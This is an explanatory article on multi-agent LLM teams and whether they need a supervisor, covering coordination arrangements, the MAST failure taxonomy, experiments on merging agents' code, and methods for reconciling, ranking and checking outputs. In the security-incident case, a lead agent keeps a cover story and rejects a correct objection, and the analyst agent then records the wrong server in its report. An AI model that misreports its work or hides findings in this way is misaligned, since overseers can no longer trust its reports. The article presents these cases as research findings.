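# Do teams of AI agents need a supervisory layer?

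## Agent teams and the forms supervision can take

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools, to pursue a goal. Developers now often give one job to several agents at once. One agent might search for information while another writes code and a third tests it, and their outputs then have to be combined into one result. A supervisory layer is anything above the working agents that reconciles, prioritises or checks their outputs. Researchers and developers disagree about whether agent teams need one, and to follow the disagreement it helps to know what the agents can see of each other's work.

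### What an agent is

A language model on its own can only produce text, but tools let it do more. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) explains that the model writes a call, such as a web search with its search terms, and the ordinary software around the model runs the search and can add the result to the text the model reads next. In an agent, this cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete. Weber notes that some writers apply "agent" to any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tools, planning or some control over the course of events. The loop matters for teams because an agent that works through many steps builds up a history that other agents do not share.

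Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this past down as a history. At step *t* the agent chooses an action from its history, the environment returns an observation, and the software appends both to the history:

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

Here π is the agent's decision rule (in practice, the language model), *E* is the environment and ⊕ means "append". If the history outgrows the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once), the software cuts it short. So the only information an agent has about its current job is what remains in its history. Two agents that run on the same model with the same instructions will have different information once they have taken different steps.

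### Why a job goes to several agents

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, gives three reasons for using more than one agent. The first is limited context. A customer-support agent diagnosing a technical fault may look up an order and pull in purchase history it does not need, running to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A separate agent can read that history and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. The second reason is parallel work, such as one agent studying a market in Asia while another studies Europe. The third is specialisation. An agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, and some roles need conflicting instructions. For example, a support agent should be patient and a code reviewer critical.

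Another reason to use a separate agent is to get a second opinion. Claude tends to prefer its own findings when it has to judge them, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task*. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends an agent with fresh context when unbiased analysis matters.

Some teams form without such a plan. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes organisations whose departments each automate their own work. The personnel department's agent then has to deal with the IT agent that grants access and the finance agent that sets up pay. Still, OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can, and Anthropic gives similar advice.

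### What passes between agents

Agents in a team communicate mostly through text. *Async multi-agent orchestration* (Chen, 2026) reduces the mechanism to a short program. Each agent has an inbox, a list of messages labeled with the sender's name. To contact another agent, an agent calls a message tool, and the program attaches the message to the result of the recipient's next tool call. Other agents don't see anything written without that tool. One agent's finding therefore enters another's history much as a search result does.

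An agent that delegates a task usually does not pass on its conversation history. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature for agent teams in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A new team member loads the project's standing instructions and receives a task description from the lead agent, but not the lead's conversation. When it finishes, the lead receives its final answer. Each agent has to rediscover or do without anything the other leaves out of these texts.

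The texts are also loose in form. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a recipient can count on getting only roughly the message it expects, and that meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error in any of them. However, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes workflows in which a script can require an agent to return data in a declared format, and the call fails if the output still does not fit after five attempts. This checks only the format, so a wrong figure in the right field would still get through.

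### Five arrangements

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called workers, and combines their results. Kim and colleagues sort agent systems by which agents may send messages to which others. They also ran a controlled comparison of the arrangements below.

| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | Who sees what | Who decides |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | No one else to talk to | The agent sees all its own work | The agent |
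| Independent team | Each agent → collection point | Each agent sees only its own work | Each agent for its own part, nobody for the whole |
| Centralised team | Orchestrator ↔ each worker | The orchestrator sees every report, a worker only its own part | The orchestrator |
| Peer team | Each agent ↔ every other agent | Each agent sees its own work and its colleagues' messages | The group |
| Hybrid team | Orchestrator ↔ each worker, and some workers ↔ each other | The orchestrator sees every report, workers see some of each other's messages | The orchestrator, with some matters settled between workers |

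Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example in which four agents research one question. Each agent reads a different type of source: academic literature, industry reports, patent filings or news. The academic agent finds an important researcher whose company the industry agent should examine.

If a single agent did all four searches, the researcher's name would already be in its history when it reached the industry reports. Kim and colleagues still count an agent that reviews its own work as a single agent, since the review happens inside the same loop.

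The agents in an independent team work without contact, so the industry agent never learns about the researcher. In the version that Kim and colleagues define, the collection point joins the outputs end to end without comparing them. A reader of the finished document might notice the connection, but nothing in the team would.

In a centralised team, also called hierarchical, the news travels indirectly. The academic agent reports to the orchestrator, which has to recognise that the finding matters to another worker and send that worker a new instruction. The orchestrator may be able to overrule workers, and it may assign and collect work over several rounds before ending the job. If it divides the task badly, workers are poorly placed to correct it because, as Reid and colleagues observe, they generally cannot see the full task.

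In a peer team, also called a flat or decentralised team, the academic agent reports its finding directly to the industry agent or writes it to a store that all the agents read. In Kim and colleagues' peer teams, the agents debate for a fixed number of rounds to reach a consensus. No member is specifically responsible for making sure the industry agent follows up the lead.

A hybrid team keeps the orchestrator but also lets the other agents message each other directly. The Claude Code feature works roughly this way. The lead creates tasks and combines the findings, while the other members write to each other by name and can pick up the next open task on their own.

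The communication links between agents do not fully determine which agents make the decisions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat the two as separate settings, since identical links can connect a planner to its specialists or a group of equals who criticise each other. Labels in the literature mix the two. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, uses *hybrid* for systems that set strategy centrally but give agents autonomy in carrying it out. This includes planner-and-executor systems that would count as centralised by their links alone. Centralised designs are among the most widely used in practice, according to *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems.

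### Redundant and complementary work

Agents do redundant work when they answer the same question and complementary work when they do different parts of one job. The links between the agents may be the same in both cases, but a supervisor can do very different things with the outputs.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a forecasting team in which three agents separately estimate the probability of the same event and a program takes the mean or the median. This step requires no understanding of the event. Reid and colleagues liken voting and averaging among agents to ensemble methods in machine learning, where combining several models corrects some of their individual errors. This works to the extent that the agents err on different cases, since neither voting nor averaging corrects a mistake they all share.

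Another example is moving a large program from one software framework to another, with each agent converting one service. Anthropic also uses this example, and warns that two agents may unknowingly edit the same file or make incompatible changes. Voting doesn't help here, because there is only one version of each part. For the parts to fit together, they must use the same names for the same data, and no step should be repeated or missing. To check this, a supervisor has to compare the parts with each other and with the whole job. In Anthropic's account, the coordinator collects the converted services and runs tests across the full system.

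Many jobs contain both kinds of work. The research workflow built into Claude Code sends agents to search the web from several angles, which is complementary work. It then puts each claim to a vote and drops those that fail, which is redundant work. For reviewing a set of changed files, Anthropic suggests using one reviewer per file, then a further agent that removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings. The reviewers can't vote on each other's findings because each has read a different file.

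### The jobs of a supervisory layer

A supervisory layer may do up to six jobs. It can divide the task and assign the parts. It can reconcile the outputs by finding where they conflict, overlap or leave gaps, and deciding which version to keep. It can prioritise, so that a serious security flaw comes before a spelling mistake. It can also check whether an output meets the requirements, and it can stop the work. Orchestrators often do several of these jobs at once. *InconLens* describes a typical orchestrator as one that breaks up the request, assigns the parts, monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or end.

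The jobs don't have to go together, though. A checker is an agent or program that accepts, rejects or returns another agent's output without producing the work itself, and it can work without an orchestrator. In one of Anthropic's patterns, no orchestrator divides or assigns the work. An agent drafts a reply to a customer, and a checker compares the draft with the product documentation, the company's preferred tone and the list of issues the customer raised. If the draft fails, the checker sends it back and names the exact fault. This repeats until the checker accepts a draft or the limit on attempts is reached.

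A team can also have an orchestrator but no checker at some steps. In Claude Code's teams, a member can be required to write a plan and request approval before it changes any files. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The member's later edits still go through the usual permission prompts.

In teams that coordinate only through a shared store, one agent may have the sole task of deciding when the store contains a sufficient answer. Anthropic warns that without a stopping rule, agents can go on reacting to each other's notes indefinitely. Even assignment needs no orchestrator if workers claim open tasks from a list and a file lock keeps two of them from claiming the same one. Weber makes the strongest claim that checking is separable. In her account, agents that check others against safety rules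 or access rights can be added to any architecture without altering it, much as logging can in conventional software.

Evidence that checkers help does not by itself show that orchestrators help, and a team that does well without a manager may still have a checker.

### Agents, program code and people as supervisors

Claude Code's documentation asks developers who coordinates the work, and Anthropic's possible answers include Claude itself, a script and the user.

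A supervising agent decides what to do turn by turn, and every result it considers takes up room in its context window. A script keeps intermediate results outside any model. Typically, it has one agent list the files to audit, starts another agent for each file and gathers the findings, and it follows the same steps on every run. A script can also check results and stop the work when a condition is met. One of Anthropic's examples keeps agents fixing a program until an automatic test for type errors passes or two rounds in a row bring no progress. But someone must be able to state the test exactly, and "these two chapters contradict each other" is hard to express in code.

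People also supervise, either by assigning separate tasks and reading the results or by inspecting the output at fixed points. Weber describes business workflows that involve a human only where a decision is critical or the system's confidence falls below a threshold. Supervisory layers often combine agents, programs and people. In a Claude Code team, the lead agent assigns the work, small programs can block a task from being marked complete, and requests for permission go to the user, since no agent can consent on the user's behalf.

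### Where opinion divides

Some argue that teams need a supervisor because agents that each see one part of a job cannot notice when their parts conflict. Others reply that dividing the job creates the conflicts, and that one agent with the whole context does better. Still others argue that agents can settle conflicts among themselves, without a supervisor, through messages, shared files and common rules.

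They disagree on three points: whether a team still outperforms a single agent given the same token budget (the amount of text it can read and write), whether a checker can recognise a wrong output, and how much a supervisor misses when it reads only the workers' reports.

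## The case for a supervisor: outputs that are plausible alone and wrong together

Suppose a company has four agents prepare a product launch. One plans the development schedule, another drafts the contract with the first customer, a third sets the price and the last writes the announcement. All four return competent documents. The schedule has the product ready on 1 March, but the contract promises delivery on 15 February. The pricing agent assumed the product would include a reporting feature that the scheduling agent has dropped to save time. The announcement mentions neither dates nor features, so it doesn't conflict with the other documents.

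An expert who read any one of these documents would probably approve it. The schedule is realistic, the contract is sound, and the price is fair for the product it describes. The mistakes only appear when someone reads the schedule next to the contract and the price. The argument that teams need a supervisory layer to catch such mistakes runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent judges its output against its own brief, meaning the instructions and material it received.
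2. No agent's brief contains the constraints between outputs, such as "the delivery date cannot come before the completion date".
3. An output can therefore satisfy its brief completely and still contradict another output.
4. To anyone who checks the outputs one at a time, the contradiction looks like a series of acceptable results. Only someone who compares them can see a failure.
5. So a team whose outputs have to fit together needs someone, or something, to compare them.

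This conclusion justifies only a comparison of the outputs, not a manager that assigns the work. The argument also depends heavily on the briefs leaving out the constraints, and a better brief might include them.

Comparing gets harder as a team grows. The number of pairs among *n* outputs is

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which gives 6 pairs for four agents and 45 for ten. Many pairs have nothing to do with each other, like the price and the announcement here. On the other hand, checking pairs is not always enough. If three agents each plan to spend 40% of a budget, any two of them stay within it, but the three together overspend by a fifth.

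When agents work in sequence, their outputs may agree with each other and still be wrong. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a team of four agents that handles industrial incidents. The first diagnoses the root cause, and the others then rate the severity, plan the repair and write the final review. Each agent reads what the earlier ones wrote, so if the first diagnosis is plausible but wrong, the repair agent produces a coherent plan for the wrong problem. A revised design adds a fifth agent, the Reconciler, which looks for contradictions across all four outputs. It also receives the original incident description, which it needs because outputs that share one mistake may not contradict each other.

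The same problem exists outside AI. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) draws on safety research showing that accidents can come from interactions between controllers that each work as designed. It concludes that checking every component cannot replace checking the whole system. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, adds that agents with individually rational objectives can produce a poor collective outcome even when one organisation governs them all.

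### Two halves of a program

Programming is a convenient place to test the argument because the combined result either passes its tests or fails them. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) used 51 tasks that each asked for a class, a group of functions that work on shared data. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote different functions of the same class. Neither saw the other's code or the part of the class that sets up the shared data. To imitate the different habits two programmers might have, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries, which store each entry under a key. A program then pasted the two sets of functions together.

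With the most detailed specification, the agents' combined code passed 58.2% of its tests on average, compared with 88.6% for a single agent that wrote the whole class and could see how it set up the shared data. When the specification contained only the functions' names and parameters, the figures fell to 24.6% and 55.8%. A function that adds a record to a list and one that looks up a record by its key can each be correct on their own, but the second will fail on data that the first has stored.

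The opposite instructions make conflicts far more likely than they would be between two ordinary agents. The experiment therefore shows how such failures arise, but not how often they happen in practice.

### How recorded teams failed

For a picture of failures that nobody planted, many writers turn to the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built it from the complete records, or traces, of agent teams at work. They collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks:

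- MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate software companies
- HyperAgent, which repairs software
- a team the researchers built for AppWorld, a set of simulated apps such as email and music
- AG2, a toolkit for building agents, which they used mainly for mathematics
- Magentic-One and OpenManus, which take on general tasks

Most of the traces came from GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the rest from models of similar age or older. All of these are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

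Six experts began by reading 150 traces from five of the frameworks, at more than 15,000 lines per trace on average. They had no fixed list of failures to look for. They wrote down what went wrong and grouped it, and they stopped when further traces produced no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, and they did this three times. Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

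$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.88, which is high but based on very few traces.

OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection, so the shares below rest mostly on a model's judgement. Its agreement with the human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked about 83% of the failures it reported.

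| Group | Failure mode | Share |
| :- | :- | -: |
| System design issues (44.2%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.4%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
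| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

The percentages add up to 100, so they are best read as shares of all the failures found, and not as shares of runs.

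None of the 14 modes is a contradiction between two finished outputs, like the one in the product launch. The closest are ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, which together make up less than 3%. The largest mode in the misalignment group, acting against one's own reasoning, can involve just one agent. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) re-examined traces labelled as misalignment. They set aside 258 from AG2, where one agent solves mathematics problems and its partner only runs code. Of 242 traces from other frameworks, just 39 clearly involved an agent failing to account for what another agent knew or intended. That number is a minimum, because they used strict criteria to find cases they could turn into test questions. Still, the misalignment group's 32% share is a poor estimate of how often agents misunderstand each other.

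MAST gives more support for a supervisor that checks the work and decides when to stop it. Repeating completed steps and not recognising the end of a task account for 28% of the failures, and missing or incorrect verification accounts for another 17%.

### Teams that already had supervisors

MAST can't show what happens when a team gains or loses a supervisor, because most of its teams already had one. In the AppWorld team, for example, a supervisor held the user's login details, and each of the other agents operated one app. In one run, the phone app's agent knew the rules for the username format but didn't pass them on, and the supervisor didn't ask for them. The logins failed repeatedly, and the team failed the task.

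Checkers did not prevent failures either. ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that compiled but had runtime bugs and had never been tested against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many checkers only looked at whether code compiled or contained leftover "to do" comments, even when told to review it thoroughly.

In another trace, an agent had to work out how long a painter needs to finish a building with 12 rooms, when each room takes seven hours and five are already done. The agent answered 14 hours. It then reviewed another agent's solution, which gave the correct answer of 49. Even with both answers to compare, it agreed with most of the other agent's reasoning, objected to a correct calculation, rated its confidence at 10 out of 10 and submitted 14 again. A later section covers how well checkers recognise errors.

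Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev. The original version completed 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. Rewriting the agents' role descriptions so that only a senior agent could end a discussion and testers had to look for unusual cases raised success to 34.4%. Separately, they added a check against the overall goal of the task. Work could now go back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review, or until it reached a limit on the number of rounds. This version completed 40.6% of the tasks, 15.6 points more than the original.

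On 32 tasks, that gain is five more working programs. The second change also gave the team more rounds of work, so the better results may not come from the check alone. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the same change raised success only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

Results for a separate checker were less encouraging in a test on 200 school-level mathematics problems, where a better prompt did at least as well. The researchers compared the standard AG2 team with a version whose prompt was improved to include a verification step and a version with a dedicated checker. On GPT-4, the new prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while the checker raised it to 85.50%, a gain that could easily be chance. On GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy by between four and five percentage points.

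Cemri and colleagues think checkers are useful but insufficient. They note that frameworks with explicit checkers, such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, generally had fewer total failures. But even their repaired ChatDev failed on more than half of its tasks. They recommend checking at several levels, from whether the code runs to whether the program does what the user asked for.

### The 41 to 87 percent figure

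MAST's often-quoted failure rates run from 41% to 86.7% depending on the framework. Cemri and colleagues warn that these rates are not comparable, because the frameworks were tested on different benchmarks. The tasks included writing small games, fixing bugs in real software, and operating simulated apps.

The rates also come from teams that the researchers ran on benchmark tasks, some of them deliberately easy, such as writing tic-tac-toe. Hayes, in *79% of Multi-Agent Failures Are Specification Problems*, an article on the trade news site Forkast, incorrectly describes the collection as "production failure traces", which would mean it came from systems that businesses use. Teams that businesses have tuned for one job may do much better, or may face harder problems than any benchmark contains, and we can't tell which from these traces.

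### Agents with private information

A newer study of recent models comes closer to the product launch, where each agent holds something the others cannot see. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6. Each ran in its own container, a sealed-off software environment, with its own documents, tools and passwords, and could learn what another agent held only by sending a message.

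In many scenarios the agents also acted for different people or companies, whose interests might conflict. The researchers sorted the failures into 20 modes. They used software to tag events in the traces and checked the important cases against logs of what each agent actually did. They make claims about which failures occur, but not about how common each one is.

One of the failure modes is delegation without integration, where an agent asks for information, receives it and then does not use it. In one run, a coordinator handling a customer's discount asked the legal specialist whether a decision was on file. The specialist replied that legal had approved the offer on condition that the price guarantee lasted at most 12 months and that any increase at renewal stayed within 7%. The coordinator never passed this decision to the agent in charge of the customer database, so the final record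 lacked the conditions. The other agents had all done what the coordinator asked, so the failure was the coordinator's own. Putting an agent in the middle therefore does not ensure that it combines what it receives.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Silo-Bench, a test in which agents have to pool their information. The agents exchange the right pieces but fail to put them together. A lead agent may also never receive the pieces. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that when different workers had read the two halves of a conflict, teams caught the conflict 10.0% of the time, compared with 18.9% for a single agent on the same cases.

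In another failure mode, an agent notices a conflict but the outcome stays the same. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent worked out that the attack had come through a server called vpn-gw-2, but the lead agent had isolated vpn-gw-1. The analyst pointed this out and asked the lead to isolate vpn-gw-2, but the lead refused. In its report, the analyst described the problem correctly and then entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated server.

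The lead already had authority over the isolation, and it had private instructions to maintain a cover story. Although the analyst's finding seems to call for someone with the authority to act on it, a supervisor can block a correct objection as easily as an incorrect one.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Such checks happened only when the scenario's rules required them. In one software release, for example, a checking step rejected a rebuilt model because its outputs differed from the original's. The team corrected the model, passed the later rounds and got approval. The checking step was mandatory, so it did not depend on an agent deciding to be careful.

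Some agents did reconcile their work without a supervisor. In one negotiation, a buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the exact terms it was about to file so that their records would match line by line, and they did. However, matching records don't guarantee a good contract. Of 175 valid agreements in the contract negotiations, 73 could have been changed to make one side better off without hurting the other.

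These findings only partly carry over to a team inside one company. Some of the failures arise only when agents have reasons to mislead each other, which the four launch agents do not have. The discount case is an exception, since all its agents worked towards the same goal. Only one group of scenarios compared central coordination with direct exchange between agents, and neither was consistently better.

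### The comparison with human organisations

Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve these problems. They argue that a badly structured organisation can fail catastrophically even if its people are highly capable, and they cite Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of disasters in high-risk technologies such as nuclear power. They also cite research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. They take this research as evidence that good design can prevent failures that individual skill does not.

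The analogy supports careful organisation more than it supports a manager. Perrow warned that extra safety measures can complicate a system and so create new ways for it to fail. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers found that decisions in a crisis often move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

The evidence from MAST is also mixed on whether structure matters more than the model. Cemri and colleagues ran MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks with two open models, the older and smaller CodeLlama and the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder. With no change to the team's organisation, switching from CodeLlama to Qwen reduced the number of runs in which the team disobeyed the task specification from 94 to 12, and the number in which it did not recognise that it had finished from 76 to 3.

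Incorrect verification fell from 56 runs with CodeLlama to 32 with Qwen, but missing or incomplete verification hardly changed, going from 55 to 51. If this pattern holds for current models, checking is the part of the work that most needs deliberate design. However, two models from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence for that prediction.

### Better briefs instead of a supervisor

Poor instructions could explain many of these failures. If all four launch agents had received the same page with an agreed delivery date and a list of features, the contract and the schedule would probably have matched without anyone checking them. Hayes takes this view of MAST and argues that new tools for controlling agents while they run address the easier half of the problem.

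The 79% in Hayes's title is too high for this purpose. In the final version of MAST, system design issues account for 44.2% of failures, and adding all misalignment between agents brings the total to about 77%. Both categories include many failures that a better brief might not fix, such as repeated steps. Even when an agent disobeys a specification, the specification may be sound. When a user asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle, it wrote one with a fixed word list. The researchers then explicitly asked for a game without a fixed list, but ChatDev again used a fixed list and introduced new errors. Yet rewriting the agents' role descriptions improved ChatDev's score by 9.4 points, so instructions do matter.

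Chacón Sartori tested the objection directly. Two agents with opposite habits again wrote parts of the same class, this time given only the names and parameters of the functions. A third agent then merged their code. In some runs it received the full specification, and in others it had only what the two writers had. In half of the runs of each kind, it also received a list of conflicts between the two versions that a program had found.

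The merged code passed 88.9% of its tests when the merging agent had the full specification and no list of conflicts, about the same as a single agent that wrote the whole class. Adding the list lowered that result by 6.6 points, and the list didn't help when the agent lacked the full specification. The list shows where two versions disagree, but the agent needed the specification to tell which one was right.

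Chacón Sartori's results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that a full specification is enough to recover from the failure. The high score came when one agent had the full specification and could read both parts, and an agent in that position is a supervisory layer. In the first experiment, the two writers had the full specification but no one reconciled their code, and it passed only 58.2% of its tests. When Chacón Sartori separated the causes of that shortfall, hiding how the class set up its data accounted for about 11 points and dividing the work for about 16.

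The merging agent may also have been close to a single agent doing the whole job. These classes are small, and with the full specification it could have rewritten most of the code. The experiment therefore can't show whether a good result came from supervision or from one agent writing the code itself.

For the product launch, a shared page would have prevented the conflict over the date if someone had known the date before the agents started. It would not have prevented the wrong price, because the scheduling agent dropped the reporting feature after the briefs had gone out. Someone would still have had to notice the change and tell the pricing agent.

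## How a supervisor reconciles, prioritises and checks

A supervisor that notices a contradiction still has to find out which version is right, decide whose work should change, and judge whether fixing the problem is worth the delay. Developers have published many systems that do parts of this, and their methods fit together into seven steps. Ordinary code can do part of each step, but the rest needs judgement from an agent or a person.

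| Step | What program code can do | What needs judgement |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1. Give each decision one owner | Record the owner and block changes by others | Recognise that two tasks involve the same decision |
| 2. Collect outputs with their sources and assumptions | Reject a report with an empty field | Notice an assumption that the worker did not write down |
| 3. Compare shared facts | Match dates and amounts that carry the same label | Recognise the same fact in different words |
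| 4. Settle conflicts from the evidence | Apply a fixed order of authority among sources | Choose a check that would settle the matter |
| 5. Rank what remains | Calculate and sort | Estimate the chance and the cost of an error |
| 6. Check the combined result | Run tests and add up totals | Decide whether the result does what the user wanted |
| 7. Release, return or stop | Count attempts and block irreversible actions | Decide whether another attempt would help |

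### One owner for each decision

Two workers can contradict each other only on a question they both answer. Lin gives an example in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. At Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, agents called planners divide a programming project and delegate the parts. Two planners that did not know about each other would build the same concept differently in different parts of the program. Cursor now instructs planners to make the design decisions themselves before they delegate, and to ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question.

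The supervisor has to set the same boundaries in the workers' briefs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a post from June 2025, describes early versions in which the lead agent gave workers instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker researched the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task.

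A decision can also change after other agents have relied on it. Cursor's agents therefore record decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document. The compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, checks these references. If two planners record contradictory decisions, an agent called the reconciler merges their documents, and the references pass the result on to the dependent code. The pricing agent in the product launch had no such link.

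### Outputs with their sources

Workers leave out a lot when they report only their findings. Zhang and colleagues planted 73 conflicting figures in collections of legal documents and asked agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 to write a report on the problems they found. When only the workers in a team could read the documents, they collectively read both conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for a single agent with a similar budget. But the workers passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read, and the team's final reports flagged 13.2% of the conflicts, compared with 16.2% for the single agent.

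A worker probably won't see anything unusual in a revenue figure if its own documents all agree on it. To find conflicts, a supervisor should therefore ask each worker not only for its conclusions but also for the figures it relied on, their sources and its assumptions. This gives the supervisor longer reports to read. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes a similar practice at Cursor, where a worker writes a handoff note listing what it did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the plan. The software then delivers the note to the planner that requested the task.

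### Comparing facts and settling conflicts

*DentAgent* (2026), a system for answering questions about dental images, keeps all its agents' evidence in one shared record. It marks each point as covered, partially covered, conflicting or uncovered, so the record shows gaps as well as contradictions. It also distinguishes supporting evidence, which is independent, from redundant evidence, which repeats an existing observation. By this distinction, two workers who read the same web page provide only one piece of independent evidence.

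Finding a conflict and resolving it can be separate jobs. In *LatticeMind* (2026), a memory system for agent teams, a conventional program looks for incompatible claims and a language model reconciles them. In a test on 50 examples, the system detected no conflicts without the program, so the model had nothing to reconcile. When the model was removed instead, the system still detected conflicts but could not resolve them. The program costs almost nothing to run, but it can only compare claims that someone has already put into a common form.

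To resolve a conflict, the supervisor has to return to the evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026), a system for checking long tasks, traces each disputed value to its source or calculation and looks for the check that would best separate the candidates. The paper expresses this as expected information gain:

$$\text{Gain}(\chi) = \mathbb{E}\left[H(b) - H(b \mid \text{result of } \chi)\right]$$

Here *b* is the current belief about which value is correct, *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and χ is a possible check. If two workers give different revenue figures for a company and the figures seem equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. Checking that both figures are in dollars gains nothing if they are, while opening the audited accounts may settle the question and gain the whole bit. The agent in *VeriHarness* estimates the gain roughly rather than calculating it. It then rules out any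 value that the evidence contradicts. If no candidate survives and the evidence doesn't establish a new value, the question stays open.

*SEPM* (2026), which gives agent teams a memory for procedures, relies more on fixed rules. It ranks the official state of the environment highest, followed by tool observations, verified documents and an agent's own inference. If two observations from the same source conflict, the system uses the later one. If different sources conflict, it needs a fresh observation. The system uses an agent's confidence to decide whether that agent's evidence qualifies, but never to choose between contradictory values.

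Neither system settles facts by counting votes, and *DentAgent* explicitly rules out majority voting. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the workers share. But an order of authority can also fail, for example when the official record is out of date.

### Which problem to look at first

Checking everything may take more time than the supervisor has. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, in which the cost of interrupting someone has to be weighed against the risk of letting an agent act alone. A simple way to rank outputs is by the loss that a minute of review can be expected to prevent:

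$$\text{priority} = \frac{p \times L}{t}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *t* is the review time. Three outputs might compare like this:

| Output | Chance of error | Loss | Review time | Priority |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Supply contract | 0.05 | $200,000 | 60 minutes | $167 per minute |
| Cost estimate | 0.3 | $10,000 | 30 minutes | $100 per minute |
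| Product description | 0.6 | $500 | 5 minutes | $60 per minute |

The supervisor reads the contract first, even though it is the least likely of the three to be wrong, because the order doesn't depend only on the chance of error.

The result depends on estimates that are hard to make. The contract would rank below the cost estimate if its chance of error were under 3%, and few teams could tell 3% from 5%. Asking an agent how sure it is may not help. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), a single agent reconciled the same set of invoices ten times. It got the answer wrong four times and expressed high confidence every time. Past reviews of similar outputs are a better guide, but only if someone sometimes reads the low-ranked outputs.

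The rule also assumes that a reviewer will find any error in the document. If the reviewer would catch 90% of errors in the cost estimate but only half of those in the contract, the estimate's priority becomes $90 per minute and the contract's becomes $83, so the order reverses. A review also may not be worth starting if there isn't time to finish it. With 35 minutes left, reading the other two documents makes more sense than reading half the contract.

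### Checking the whole, and when to stop

Some checks are only possible once the workers' parts have been combined. In Anthropic's research system, a separate agent goes through the finished report and finds the passage in the sources that supports each claim. This can expose a claim with no source, but it won't reveal a subject that none of the workers researched. To find missing subjects, the supervisor has to compare the report with the original request.

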